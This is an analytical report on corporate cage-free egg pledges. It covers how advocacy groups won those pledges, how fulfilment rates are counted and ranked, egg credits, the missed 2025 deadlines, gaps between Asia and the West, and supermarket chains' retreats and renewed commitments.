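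Global pledges matter most in countries where campaigning is hard. Beck described many Asian countries as practically impossible to campaign in, but a group there can hold a company to a promise made under pressure elsewhere. The alliance asks companies to translate their global policies into local languages so that suppliers and customers can read them. Ross describes a "feedback loop" in which a global campaign gives local groups a stronger case at home, and each local pledge makes it harder for the head office to claim that the change is impossible. Carrefour's Taiwanese branch became the first supermarket in Asia to promise to go cage-free after a Taiwanese member group and the alliance took the negotiation to the company's headquarters in Paris.

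A pledge that covers several countries can still exclude much of a company's business. Carrefour has made a pledge for every country where it owns most of the business, but where it only licenses its name, campaigners also have to persuade the licence-holder. Kewpie, a Japanese mayonnaise maker that buys 4 billion eggs a year, released a cage-free policy for its Asian markets in 2024 after a campaign. The alliance estimates that this will spare 700,000 hens a year. At roughly 300 eggs per hen per year, Kewpie's purchases require about 13 million hens, so the policy covers about one in twenty of them.

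### One fight that others can see

Even with 84 member groups, the Open Wing Alliance could not campaign against thousands of companies. Johnston told Amber that it doesn't need to, because one campaign may produce many pledges. Bad publicity costs a company money, and beyond a certain point it costs more than switching to cage-free eggs. Once campaigners have pushed one company past that point, they can show its competitors what happened, and those competitors can avoid a similar campaign by signing a pledge early.

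The target's competitors have to believe that they would be next. Johnston wanted companies to see The Humane League as "completely relentless", because executives could easily brush off a group that tended to lose interest. If other companies are watching, spending months on one stubborn restaurant chain may be worth the money even when that chain's eggs alone would not justify it. The campaign also shows those companies how long the campaigners are prepared to go on, and giving up would weaken every later warning.

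The alliance took this risk in 2020, when many members had stopped campaigning because of the pandemic. It staged protests in seven countries against Restaurant Brands International, the owner of Burger King, and collected more than 270,000 signatures. Ellie Ponders of The Humane League told Berlin that a failure might have made groups hesitate longer. The company agreed to a global policy, and the alliance targeted Yum! a year later.

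Some companies are hard to pressure this way. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals*, an evidence review last updated in September 2025, says pressure is likely to work best on large consumer brands that compete on reputation, in countries where a few retailers sell most of the food. India's egg trade has many small sellers and much of it is informal, so even a successful campaign there would reach few hens. The review says its conclusions about where campaigns succeed rest partly on theory and expert opinion.

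Companies can make threats too. Johnston says that farm animal campaigners run into defamation law "all the time", and that companies use it to scare off critics whether or not the criticism is true. A small charity may be unable to afford even a case it would win. Carley Betts of the Open Wing Alliance said on the *50th Episode Special* of How I Learned to Love Shrimp, a podcast about animal advocacy, that companies had sued some groups over their campaigns. She added that in Japan a company can sue over a public accusation even if it is true. Over the previous couple of years, she had noticed more fear of confrontation and more groups turning to friendly talks.

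Companies also take threats less seriously when campaigners have failed to carry out earlier ones. Schiønning believes that many companies now expect to miss their deadlines without facing a campaign.

### Did dialogue or the threat win the pledges?

People inside the alliance give seemingly conflicting accounts of how it won its pledges. Ross says the overwhelming majority came from negotiation without a campaign. Beck says most global pledges came through dialogue. Betts says almost every major pledge came from some kind of pressure, and rarely from friendly relationships or polite requests.

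Chicken Watch has a column headed "Campaign or Dialogue?". Among 97 of its entries, mostly egg and chicken-meat pledges from 2018 and 2019, 73 are marked dialogue, 11 campaign and 11 both, while two are blank. These entries are not a random sample, but they fit Ross's description. They don't divide neatly by company size, since Danone and the American restaurant chain Denny's appear under dialogue and a Mexican pastry shop appears under campaign. Betts's and Ross's accounts therefore can't be reconciled simply by saying that large companies had to be forced and small ones signed willingly, which would make Betts right about the major pledges and Ross right about the total.

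Much of the conflict comes from how people use the words "pressure" and "dialogue". Betts counts as pressure any case in which campaigners make clear that a campaign could follow a refusal. Ross's meeting with Carrefour fits that definition, but under the database's definition it was presumably dialogue, since nobody appears to have launched a campaign, although Carrefour's entry is one of the two left blank. Carrefour's executives understood the threat at the time, though they can laugh about it now. Years later they told Ross that they remembered wondering who these Americans were, warning them that their brand "will be defaced in every market around the world".

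A company and the alliance can also describe a campaign more politely after they settle. In QSR magazine's *Yum! Brands Makes Progress on Cage-Free Eggs Commitment*, the alliance says the Yum! pledge came after "a collaboration" between the two sides. Anyone who knew the case only from that announcement would classify it as dialogue. Both sides benefit from the politer word because the company doesn't want to look beaten and the alliance needs its cooperation to get the pledge carried out. When several groups approach the same company, it may sign with the friendliest one, which then gets the credit for what the others' protests achieved.

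In France, a campaign against one supermarket chain may have led two others to make pledges quietly. Intermarché agreed to a set of standards for meat chickens on 26 September 2019, which Chicken Watch attributes to a campaign. Auchan accepted similar standards on 18 October and Système U on 28 October, both through dialogue. This is the pattern Johnston describes, with one public fight and two quiet settlements within five weeks. This is only one case, though, and all three companies may have been negotiating for months.

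Betts's definition is so broad that it is hard to prove wrong. Any company that meets a group known for protests could be responding to a threat, even if nobody mentions one. Some companies made pledges when they had very little to fear. Emre Kaplan, who runs the Turkish group that worked on CarrefourSA, recalls a few easy wins that took only some emails and one or two conversations, before anyone had done much outreach in the country. In Japan, staff of The Humane League told companies that the cage-free movement would reach them eventually and that they would do better to prepare early. That is closer to a forecast than a threat, and Beck says it worked well. Most likely, some companies sign because the change is cheap or they find the argument convincing, while the threat moves many that would otherwise have refused. Nobody has good figures for the size of each group.

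Chicken Watch lists only companies that made pledges, so there is no way to tell from it how often a polite request failed. A more useful log would include every company the groups approached, the date of each contact, whether anyone mentioned a campaign, and whether a competitor was the target of one at the time. If companies pledge mainly because of the threat of a campaign, pledges won through dialogue should cluster in the weeks after a public campaign, and more so among the target's close competitors than among companies in other trades. If persuasion is the main reason, those pledges should follow the number of meetings and the supply of affordable cage-free eggs.

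Japanese companies that sell only in Japan would make another useful comparison, because campaigners can put little pressure on them at home and have no foreign branches to protest against. Multinationals based in Japan would be unsuitable because they do have foreign branches. Toridoll, a Japanese restaurant company, ignored the alliance's first request for a meeting and negotiated only after a campaign in 2022. Its subsequent pledge covered restaurants in 27 countries.

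An experiment would provide stronger evidence. A group could write to several hundred small companies and choose at random which letters mentioned a possible campaign. There are too few large companies for this, and they watch each other so closely that a retailer whose letter left out the warning would soon hear about a competitor's letter that included it. The group would also have to withhold the warning from half the companies, which would be hard for people who believe the warning is what works.

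## How campaigners track and rank egg pledges

By the time a ten-year pledge falls due, the executive who signed it may have left and the company may have deleted the web page announcing it. Campaigners therefore keep their own record of each company's pledge. They use it to calculate a yearly fulfilment rate and to decide which companies to campaign against next.

### What Chicken Watch records

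Chicken Watch has a row for each pledge. The row gives the company's name and trade, the terms of the pledge, the countries it covers, the date the company made it and the deadline. It usually also links to the company's website and to a saved copy of the announcement, so campaigners can still prove what the company promised if it deletes the page.

A multinational can have several rows. Hilton has one for Japan, and McDonald's has one for France. Les Mousquetaires, a French retail group, has two rows for a single chicken-meat policy because it runs two chains, Intermarché and Netto. The number of pledges is therefore higher than the number of companies, although campaigners often treat the two numbers as the same in press releases.

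The Open Wing Alliance's *Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Report* (2022) uses Chicken Watch data to sort pledges past their deadlines into three statuses. "Fulfilled" means the company has finished switching to cage-free eggs. "Reporting" means it has published some progress but still buys eggs from caged hens, whether it is 5 per cent or 98 per cent cage-free. "Not Reporting" means it has published no progress.

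A company earns the first status by announcing that all its eggs come from cage-free farms. Faunalytics says campaigners can check this by reading the company's website and reports, asking a supplier, or relying on an outside audit. An audit is the strongest check, but somebody has to pay for it. A supplier can confirm what it sold to the company but may not know what the company bought elsewhere. Reading the company's reports costs almost nothing, but campaigners then have to take the company's word. Chicken Watch has columns for a company's progress report but none for an audit, so its users can't tell which fulfilled pledges anyone has verified independently.

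An honest company can still be wrong about whether its eggs are cage-free. The research summarised in Faunalytics' *Cage-Free Hotel Pledges Mean Little Without Strong Regulation* found that many hotel companies lack the systems to know this, particularly outside the United States and the European Union. Companies also measure progress differently. According to LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release on behalf of Asian animal groups, the hotel company Marriott reports the share of its egg spending that goes on cage-free eggs, while its competitor IHG reports the share of its hotels that are "aligned" with its pledge, counting hotels that serve no eggs as aligned.

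### The yearly fulfilment rate

The Open Wing Alliance publishes a fulfilment rate each year. The percentages are easy to follow, but the counts behind them are harder to compare because they don't always measure the same thing. Ethical Marketing News' *88% of corporate cage-free commitments have been fulfilled*, which carries the alliance's 2022 announcement, gives 982 as both the number of pledges that had fallen due and the number of companies that had fulfilled their pledges. The Open Wing Alliance (2023) counted 1,157 companies that had fulfilled their pledges, while The Humane League's *At 89%, the cage-free policy fulfillment rate is still holding strong* (2024) counted 1,201 fulfilled pledges. In Ethical Marketing News' *New Report* (2025), 1,147 is the number of companies whose deadlines had passed, whether or not they had fulfilled their pledges.

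| Deadlines up to the end of | Date of count | Fulfilled | Number published with the rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | April 2021 | 85% | None | Open Wing Alliance |
| 2021 | April 2022 | 88% | 982, with two meanings | Ethical Marketing News |
| 2022 | Spring 2023 | 89% | 1,157 companies finished | Open Wing Alliance |
| 2023 | April 2024 | 89% | 1,201 pledges fulfilled | The Humane League |
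| 2024 | July 2025 | 92% | 1,147 companies with pledges due | Ethical Marketing News |

The number of pledges due should grow every year, because each count includes all earlier deadlines. But if 1,201 fulfilled pledges were 89 per cent of those due by the end of 2023, about 1,350 had fallen due, and the following year's count covers only 1,147 companies. The alliance may have switched from counting pledges to counting companies, or removed companies that had closed. It may also have removed pledges that companies had withdrawn, which would raise the rate whenever a company gave up. The 2022 report has no status for a withdrawn pledge. Any of these changes could account for the whole rise from 89 to 92 per cent.

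The rate also includes pledges that companies fulfilled late, so it doesn't show how many finished on time. Sarfas (2025), in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, wrote that the vast majority of companies with 2024 deadlines met them on time, but the alliance counted in July 2025, about seven months after the last of those deadlines. Late fulfilment can noticeably raise the rate. Someone working on the reports commented on the EA Forum post *89% of cage-free egg commitments* that the rate for deadlines up to 2023 had since risen from 89 to 93 per cent.

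A commenter on a post by Betts (2025) suggested counting at the end of each deadline year instead. Betts replied that the alliance normally used figures from April, but had postponed the 2025 report to work on an investigation of egg farms. Betts added that the April rate would also have been higher than the previous year's. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the alliance chose a flattering month, but it doesn't show how many companies met their deadlines.

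The alliance predicted in 2022 that companies would fulfil every pledge due by 2025 on time. Faunalytics found in February 2026 that the fulfilment rate was 93 per cent for 2024 deadlines but 64 per cent once it included pledges due in 2025.

### Nine small buyers and one large one

In August 2025 the alliance counted more than 2,750 companies with cage-free pledges. Of the 1,147 with deadlines up to 2024, 92 per cent had fulfilled their pledges. That is about 1,055 companies, or 38 per cent of the total, though the true share was somewhat higher because some companies with later deadlines had finished early. Two months later Sarfas (2025), in *Fair and Fowl*, opened with "92% of cage-free commitments now fulfilled" and mentioned only further down that this applied to deadlines up to 2024. Companies that chose an early deadline probably tended to be those that could change most easily, so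 their record is a poor guide to how the rest will do.

Companies that publish nothing count against the rate. In the 2023 report, they made up 7 per cent of those whose deadline had passed, and another 4 per cent had reported progress without finishing. Counting both groups as failures is strict, and it hides how far each company has got. In its analysis of grocers, Open Philanthropy assumed that a company that published nothing sold no cage-free eggs. EggTrack, run by the animal group Compassion in World Farming, records partial progress. Its 2023 edition showed an average of 75 per cent cage-free across 715 pledges (Compassion in World Farming, 2024).

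The fulfilment rate also excludes companies that never made a pledge, which makes regional comparisons misleading. Companies had fulfilled 86 per cent of the pledges due by 2024 in Asia and 77 per cent in North America. Yet nearly 46 per cent of American hens were cage-free by then, while a Humane League employee commenting on *Cage-free in the US* thought at most 2 to 3 per cent of Asian eggs were cage-free.

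The most serious omission from the fulfilment rate is company size. Suppose that ten companies have pledges due. Nine of them buy 1 million eggs a year each, and the tenth, a supermarket chain, buys 91 million. If the nine keep their pledges and the chain breaks its own, the fulfilment rate is 90 per cent when measured by companies but only 9 per cent when measured by eggs.

Weighting by size also ignores any progress the chain made before it missed its deadline. If 60 per cent of the chain's eggs are cage-free, they add 54.6 million to the small companies' 9 million, bringing the cage-free share of all the eggs to about 64 per cent. This share is the most useful figure for judging what has happened to the hens, but nobody can calculate it unless the chain publishes its own percentage.

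The ordinary rate can also make progress look worse than it is. If the chain had complied and the nine small companies had not, the rate would be 10 per cent by company and 91 per cent by eggs. McDonald's, which uses two billion eggs a year, finished its American switch two years early, according to The Humane League. A count of pledges gives that switch the same weight as a bakery's switch of a few thousand eggs.

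A commenter on Betts's post asked the alliance to weight its rate by hens or eggs, in case larger buyers were keeping fewer of their promises. Betts answered the question about dates but not this one. Some evidence supports the commenter's concern. The Business Benchmark on Farm Animal Welfare assesses 149 of the world's largest food companies. Food & Drink Technology's *BBFAW* (2026) reports that 139 of them have eggs in their supply chains and that 69 per cent of those have a target for ending cages. Only 18 per cent have gone completely cage-free, according to New Food. That figure is not directly comparable with the alliance's 92 per cent, because the benchmark includes companies whose deadlines are still to come.

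Retailers buy most of the eggs that American pledges cover, so a few supermarket chains could largely determine a rate weighted by size. Kroger, one of these chains, missed its 2025 deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* (2026).

### Do egg credits count?

An egg credit lets a company support cage-free farming without buying the eggs. Each credit the company pays for represents a certain quantity of cage-free eggs. The farmer sells the eggs to someone else, and the company can keep buying eggs from caged hens. Credits are intended for countries where cage-free eggs are hard to find. According to Sarfas, Compass was the first company to commit publicly to using them, under the name "impact incentives", and Aramark soon followed.

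Lagardère Travel Retail has more than 4,900 shops and restaurants, many in airports and railway stations. In February 2026 the Open Wing Alliance (2026) announced that the company had fulfilled its pledge in every country where it operates. In Asia, however, only 62 per cent of its supply was physical cage-free eggs, and credits made up the other 38 per cent. The alliance described Lagardère as the first company to report credits as part of full global fulfilment, so credits had probably done little to raise the 92 per cent rate of the previous July.

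By Faunalytics' definition, Lagardère has not finished going cage-free, because not all the eggs it uses come from cage-free farms. The case for accepting credits is that if Lagardère's money moves hens out of cages on a farm that doesn't supply it, those hens benefit just as much as if it had bought their eggs. Another argument is that a company with a few airport cafés in a country may have no cage-free supplier nearby and too little business to attract one.

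This argument works only if the payment changes what the farmer does. A credit from a barn that was already built and profitable may not help any hens. The argument also fails if two companies claim the same eggs, as could happen if a farmer sold the credits to Lagardère and the eggs themselves to a hotel as cage-free. The alliance's announcement calls the credits "credible" but doesn't say who checks either point. Credits could also become a cheap way to avoid looking for a supplier.

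It would be more accurate to record Lagardère as 62 per cent cage-free in Asia, with credits for the remainder. That would still acknowledge what it has paid for, and it would be easy because the company published the split. If the alliance calls the pledge fully met, it will be harder to object when another company covers 90 per cent of its eggs with credits. Companies may try to stretch the definition in other ways too. According to LiveNews.co.nz, the April 2026 version of Aramark's progress update mentioned "enriched cages and credits", although a cage-free pledge rules out enriched cages.

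### Early Birds and Bad Eggs

The fulfilment rate doesn't identify individual companies, but two annual rankings do, much as the Future of Life Institute's index does for AI companies. The Open Wing Alliance publishes *Fair and Fowl*, which covers companies with global pledges in five sectors: hospitality, manufacturing, restaurants, retail and food service. It lists companies making consistent progress as "Early Birds" and those that have made little progress or won't disclose it as "Bad Eggs". A company can show progress by publishing its cage-free percentages for the world and for each region, setting intermediate targets or pledging to use credits.

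A company can therefore be an Early Bird before it has fulfilled its pledge. Foodservice Footprint's *Food businesses crack cage-free challenge* reports that the 2025 edition rated 82 per cent of companies with global pledges as making good progress. Rewarding disclosure makes sense while many pledges are incomplete, because it gives campaigners figures to hold a company to the following year. But a company that has fallen behind has reason to disclose only if publishing nothing would hurt its standing more than publishing poor figures.

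A company with a good record of disclosure may still fail to keep its pledge. In its 2025 fulfilment report, the alliance praised Unilever, among others, for publishing a statement on credits. In 2026 The Humane League accused Unilever and five other companies of abandoning their pledges, in a campaign linked to that year's *Fair and Fowl*. The others were Aldi Süd, Norwegian Cruise Line, Wyndham Hotels, the airline caterer LSG Group and the bakery chain Le Pain Quotidien.

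The Humane League's Cage-Free Eggsposé covers pledges in the United States. Earlier editions concentrated on restaurants, but *The 2026 Eggsposé* (The Humane League, 2026) announced separate reports on food service, packaged goods and restaurants. Fergus (2026) described the food-service results in *2026 Eggsposé*. Five caterers had fulfilled their pledges, four had removed their policies entirely, and one, OPAA! Food Management, still had a partial policy but had stopped reporting progress. The three largest caterers, Aramark, Compass and Sodexo, are not in any of these groups in Fergus's summary.

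The report on manufacturers has a "Hall of Fame" and a "Hall of Shame". *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026) gives the reasons for the placings. Hershey is in the Hall of Fame because it has been fully cage-free since 2022. Land O'Lakes is in the Hall of Shame because it removed its policy, doesn't report and missed its 2025 deadline. A company can dispute reasons like these more easily than a grade given without explanation.

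Readers still need to check what each ranking covers, including which countries. Campbell's is in the Hall of Fame for its eggs, but in the same year it fell a tier in the Business Benchmark, which assesses the treatment of farm animals more generally. The Humane League's *Here Are the Food Manufacturers That Kept Their Word to Animals* (2026) lists PepsiCo among companies that say all their eggs are cage-free, then reports that PepsiCo is still working on its global pledge. Both can be true if the first statement is only about the United States.

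### From a low rank to a new campaign

The Humane League targeted companies at the bottom of the manufacturers' ranking. Its *THESE HOUSEHOLD BRANDS BROKE THEIR WORD* (2026) asks supporters to message decision-makers at Land O'Lakes, HP Hood, Ruiz Foods and Flowers Foods, all four from the Hall of Shame. The headline uses brand names that shoppers are more likely to recognise, such as Tastykake for Flowers Foods and El Monterey for Ruiz Foods.

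The Humane League's *TELL CORPORATE EXECS* does the same with the six companies from the *Fair and Fowl* campaign. These companies have already promised to give up cages, so campaigners no longer have to persuade executives that cages are wrong. Instead of seeking a new pledge, as in an ordinary cage-free campaign, they ask the companies to reinstate the old one and publish a timetable.

Caterers are harder to shame publicly because shoppers rarely know which company runs a hospital canteen. Fergus therefore also asks readers to contact the universities, hospitals and arenas that hire caterers. A caterer probably worries more about a university threatening to switch to another company than about a few hundred emails from strangers.

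The high fulfilment rate helps these campaigns because it makes the remaining companies look isolated. *TELL CORPORATE EXECS* tells supporters that the rest of the industry is moving on without the six. This gives the alliance a reason to prefer a high rate, and the alliance also decides how to count pledges and which companies to rank last. This doesn't make its figures wrong, but it is a good reason to want outside audits and a published rule for counting withdrawn pledges.

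Some companies at the top also use the rankings, as the caterer Whitsons (2026) did when it advertised its place in the Eggsposé on its website. The Humane League employee who commented on *Cage-free in the US* thought fear of bad publicity had more influence. The employee said reports comparing companies that had kept their pledges with laggards "work well", but offered no figures. The five caterers that Fergus praises had all finished by 2021, so if the 2026 ranking changes anything, it will be among the companies at the bottom.

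## The 2025 deadline: promises kept, postponed and withdrawn

More than 1,000 cage-free pledges, about 40 per cent of the world total, were due in 2025. By 2 February 2026, companies had fulfilled 64 per cent of the pledges with deadlines up to the end of 2025, according to Chicken Watch data that Faunalytics published. The rate for 2024 deadlines was 93 per cent. The 64 per cent includes all the older pledges, most of which companies had kept, so the rate for pledges due in 2025 alone was lower than 64 per cent.

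### About three in ten

Companies had kept only about three in ten of the pledges due in 2025, if the 93 per cent rate applies to every earlier pledge and there were 1,147 of those, the number of companies Ethical Marketing News gives for deadlines up to 2024. On those assumptions, companies had kept about 1,067 of the older pledges. Adding 1,000 pledges for 2025 brings the total to 2,147, of which 64 per cent, or 1,374, had been kept. Subtracting the 1,067 older pledges leaves 307 kept for 2025.

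The least reliable number here is 1,147, because it counts companies, while the 1,000 counts pledges. The alliance's 2024 figures imply about 1,350 older pledges, which would lower the result to 25 per cent. If there were only as many older pledges as new ones, the result would be 35 per cent. The 1,000 is more reliable, since it is consistent with the worldwide total of about 2,600.

The February count was also early. Many companies publish their figures for a year in the following spring or summer, so some that finished switching to cage-free eggs in December 2025 would still have appeared late. Earlier rates rose by several percentage points after the alliance first published them, and this one probably will too.

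A newer count is more favourable. Compassion in World Farming's progress report, EggTrack, found that companies had fulfilled 48 per cent of 415 pledges with a 2025 deadline, or about 200, according to Foodservice Footprint's *Egg challenge not quite cracked*. EggTrack follows 602 businesses, far fewer than Chicken Watch, and they may be larger and more used to reporting. If Chicken Watch also includes all 415 pledges, companies had kept roughly 100 of the 600 or so others in its count. EggTrack's later date may also explain part of the difference. By either count, companies had kept fewer than half of their 2025 pledges.

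Many companies had still made progress. Pledges with reported figures in EggTrack were on average 85 per cent fulfilled, up from 75 per cent in 2023. In Britain the average was 97 per cent, but only 31 of 49 companies had finished. Sodexo's British and Irish business was 99 per cent cage-free for shell eggs but 59 per cent for liquid, dried and other processed eggs. The averages exclude companies that publish no figures, so overall progress is probably lower.

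### How companies backed out

Of the 852 pledges EggTrack followed, companies had postponed 61, removed the deadline from 29 and withdrawn 50. These 140 changes affected about one pledge in six. Only 21 of the 61 postponed pledges came with a new timetable for reaching 100 per cent. About 216 of the pledges due in 2025 were unfulfilled. Even if all 140 changes were to pledges due that year, companies had let the deadline pass on at least 76 or so others without changing the pledge.

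Ahold Delhaize, which owns Food Lion, Stop & Shop and Hannaford, promised to sell only cage-free eggs "by 2025 or sooner", as Humane World for Animals' *Breaking news* reported at the time, but later postponed the deadline to 2032. Ahold Delhaize USA's *Advancing Animal Welfare* (2026) reports that cage-free eggs made up 29 per cent of the company's egg sales in 2025, up from 25 per cent in each of the two previous years.

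Kroger replaced its 2025 pledge before the deadline, which it then missed. In 2016 it launched a cheaper own brand of cage-free eggs, which Addady (2016), in *Kroger Is Making Cage-Free Eggs More Affordable*, linked to its pledge to sell only cage-free eggs by 2025. In 2022 it changed its goal to 70 per cent by 2030, according to Greene (2026), in *Outrage Grows in Chicago and Atlanta as Kroger Faces Backlash*, so it can say that it is not late. This is a bigger retreat than Ahold Delhaize's, because Kroger has set no date for the remaining 30 per cent and could keep selling eggs from caged hens indefinitely without breaking its new goal.

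Kraft Heinz narrowed its pledge to North America and Europe, where its animal-welfare policy of September 2026 promises only cage-free eggs. Elsewhere, LiveNews.co.nz reports, the company will "continue to monitor the availability and affordability of cage-free eggs". Burrows reports in *Cracking progress on cage-free eggs while others fall fowl of commitments* that the Open Wing Alliance praised Kraft Heinz and other manufacturers in its 2025 ranking, *Fair and Fowl*. The Alliance rewarded companies for reporting progress and planning their next steps, but neither committed Kraft Heinz to making further progress.

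When Unilever withdrew its 2018 global pledge, 68 per cent of its eggs worldwide were cage-free, including all of those in Europe and North America, according to Compassion in World Farming. The practical result is hard to distinguish from Kraft Heinz's, since both companies still promise or use cage-free eggs in the West and no longer promise them elsewhere. But Unilever announced that it was ending its promise, while Kraft Heinz issued a new policy containing a smaller one. Unilever's approach is easier to criticise, which gives other companies a reason to prefer Kraft Heinz's.

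Some companies stop mentioning the subject. Flowers Foods and the dairy company HP Hood removed their policies and don't report, according to Ohlemeier, and Ruiz Foods has a policy whose scope is unclear. Inspire Brands, which owns Dunkin' and Arby's, once said that each of its chains that served eggs had committed to cage-free eggs globally by 2025. LiveNews.co.nz found that Inspire's website no longer states this goal. The website now says that Arby's has met its commitment and that Dunkin' and another chain, Sonic, "continue to make positive progress". According to the last published figure for Dunkin', from a 2022 report, about 30 per cent of the eggs on its American breakfast sandwiches were cage-free.

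These distinctions affect what campaigners can do next. A company that has postponed its pledge still accepts the goal, so the argument is about dates and milestones. After a withdrawal, campaigners have to win the promise again. When a company goes silent, campaigners may have to find out whether it has made progress before they can accuse it of anything specific.

### The gap between Asia and the West

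Global pledges were supposed to help hens in countries where campaigning is difficult, but many companies have kept their pledges at home and not in Asia. In October 2026, more than fifty advocates protested in Bangkok against ten companies that had each promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025. By early November, none had confirmed that it used only cage-free eggs in Asia. The advocates collected the following figures from the companies' own reports, and LiveNews.co.nz published them.

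| Company | What it measures | West | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHG | Hotels "aligned" with the pledge, 2025 | US 99.2%, Europe 79.9% | Greater China 0% |
| Marriott | Egg spending at hotels it manages, 2025 | US 90.84% | Greater China 59.13% |
| Unilever | Eggs | Europe and North America 100% | Asia and Oceania 7% (2023) |
| Aramark | Eggs, 2025 | Europe 83%, US 77% | No separate figure |
| Grupo Bimbo | Eggs, 2025 | North America 46% | 57% for Europe, Asia and Africa together |

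Grupo Bimbo, a Mexican bakery company, doesn't fit the pattern because its North American figure is the lower of its two. The other figure combines three continents, so high European numbers may be offsetting low Asian ones.

Across all companies, Asia's fulfilment rate was 86 per cent for deadlines up to 2024 but 58 per cent once Faunalytics included 2025. Europe's was 70 per cent, Africa's 62 and Latin America's 50. The gap between Asia and the West is smaller in these rates than in the table. One reason may be that a hotel group's pledge for one Asian country counts as much in them as Unilever's pledge for the world.

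Companies have found cage-free promises particularly hard to keep in China. *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* (Mukha, 2026), which draws on interviews with company representatives, reports that most businesses that promised cage-free eggs there by 2025 have not delivered them. Farmers in China and South-East Asia report shortages of land, higher running costs and trouble controlling disease. According to Faunalytics, many Chinese shoppers also don't know the term "cage-free", although they like "free-range" eggs.

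Hotel groups have also made global promises about kitchens they don't fully control. Many of their hotels belong to franchisees, who pay to use the brand but buy their own eggs. In several markets, the share of cage-free eggs is 20 to 50 percentage points lower at franchised hotels than at hotels the brand manages itself, according to Faunalytics. Most hotels also buy eggs on short contracts, while a farmer who borrows to build a new barn may need a buyer who will commit for several years.

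Two hotel groups have done much better, and the advocates in Bangkok used them to argue that the others could too. Hilton reports that cage-free eggs make up all the eggs its managed hotels buy in the Philippines and more than 95 per cent in Malaysia and Thailand. Among Accor's hotels, 91 per cent in South Korea and 80 per cent in Thailand offered only cage-free eggs at the end of 2025. Hilton's figures exclude franchised hotels, where progress is usually slower, but they show that a large buyer can find cage-free eggs in these countries.

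The examples are less persuasive for manufacturers. A hotel needs eggs for breakfast, while a mayonnaise maker such as Unilever needs large amounts of processed egg, which may be harder to find. But supply alone doesn't explain why Unilever and Kraft Heinz limited their commitments to North America and Europe. Both companies describe these as their "biggest markets", and campaigners have been most able to embarrass them there. A company that goes cage-free in those markets has satisfied most of the customers who might have joined a boycott, and those customers are unlikely to ask about the eggs in products sold elsewhere.

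Sodexo has postponed its deadline to 2035 in countries where the supply of cage-free eggs is still developing. Radisson, another hotel group, has said that it will focus on making the change and won't set more public deadlines where it sees no credible way to meet them. That is defensible for a company that has learned from setting one date too early, but it removes the main thing outsiders could check.

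### Price, bird flu and supply

Companies give much the same reasons for missing the deadline in America. Kroger says in *Laying Hen Welfare* (2026), a statement to customers, that its cage-free eggs cost about 30 per cent more to produce than ordinary eggs. It argues that a faster change would hurt its poorest customers, and says that bird flu has made even the 70 per cent target difficult to meet. Ahold Delhaize also blames bird flu and other supply disruptions for shortages in 2025.

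Campaigners reply that the emergency is over. The Humane League says that egg prices have stabilised and supply has recovered. Advocates told Faunalytics that bird flu had struck before and that companies had had years to prepare. American restaurants and convenience stores that had kept their pledges took 6.57 years on average, well under the ten years that most companies gave themselves. This suggests that ten years was not unreasonably short, although these businesses may have had an easier job than supermarkets.

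Bird flu explains empty shelves in a particular month better than it explains why Ahold Delhaize's cage-free share was 25 per cent in both 2023 and 2024, or why a new deadline was set seven years after the old one. A company whose only problem was an outbreak would probably ask for just another year or two.

The argument that cage-free eggs were in short supply is stronger than campaigners usually admit, at least for the industry as a whole. One researcher estimated that 75 per cent of American hens would have to be cage-free by 2025 for companies to keep all their pledges, and only 46 per cent were. There would not have been enough eggs if every company had tried to keep its promise at once. But farmers had built too few barns partly because companies had ordered too few eggs. In an industry survey of 37 American producers, none expected a persistent shortage of cage-free eggs in 2025 or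 2026 and 49 per cent expected ample supply, presumably because they did not expect all their customers to keep their pledges.

Price is the most serious objection, and the figures vary. American producers told researchers that cage-free housing cost them at least 8 to 19 per cent more, which is below Kroger's figure of 30 per cent. Faunalytics puts the difference in shops at 21 to 23 cents a dozen. Kroger may have more expensive suppliers or may be counting different costs. Its concern for poor customers is still reasonable, since people who buy the cheapest eggs would have to pay more if shops stopped selling them.

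Ahold Delhaize's figures show why it is hard for supermarkets to go fully cage-free. In 2025, 65 per cent of the kinds of egg on its shelves were cage-free, but they made up only 29 per cent of egg sales. Even when a supermarket stocks more cage-free eggs, most shoppers still choose the cheaper ones. To reach 100 per cent, it has to stop selling caged eggs and risk losing customers to a competitor that keeps them. Caterers and restaurants don't face the same choice, because their customers buy a meal and seldom know what the eggs in it cost.

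Some supermarkets have overcome this problem. Retailers averaged 93 per cent worldwide in EggTrack, the highest of any sector, and Tesco's British business has been cage-free since 2023. The difficulty seems greatest where large competitors still sell caged eggs and no law prevents it.

### Ahold Delhaize returns to its promise

Several campaigners told Faunalytics that they would renegotiate deadlines with companies that had fallen behind on their cage-free promises, ask them for yearly targets and help them find suppliers. They planned to use public pressure against companies that stalled or moved their dates without explanation.

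Ahold Delhaize faced about a year of pressure from advocates. In November 2025, advocates accompanied by a state legislator delivered a petition from more than 6,000 people to the Maine headquarters of Hannaford, one of the company's chains. On 3 March 2026, Mercy For Animals announced that the company had agreed to publish targets for every second year, report annually and mark cage-free eggs clearly on the shelves of all its American stores (Greene, 2026, *Ahold Delhaize Announces Accountability Roadmap for Cage-Free Transition*). Animal Equality estimated that the commitment would affect 5 to 7 million hens.

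Accounts of this victory differ. Faunalytics credits the campaign with getting the company to recommit to 100 per cent by 2032. Greene says the company had already moved its deadline to 2032 and the campaign won the interim steps. The company's update supports Greene, since it describes full conversion by 2032 as an existing goal and only the 2026 and 2028 milestones as new. The campaign therefore made the delayed promise easier to check but did not restore the 2025 deadline.

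The milestones still improve on the original pledge, which had no interim targets over its ten years. Cage-free eggs should make up 35 per cent of sales in 2026, 56 per cent in 2028, 70 per cent in 2030 and 100 per cent in 2032, so campaigners can find out within a year whether the company is on course. But the plan leaves 30 percentage points for the last two years, as much as the company had achieved in total when it published the plan. It also makes an exception for the rules of WIC, a federal programme that provides food to low-income mothers and young children.

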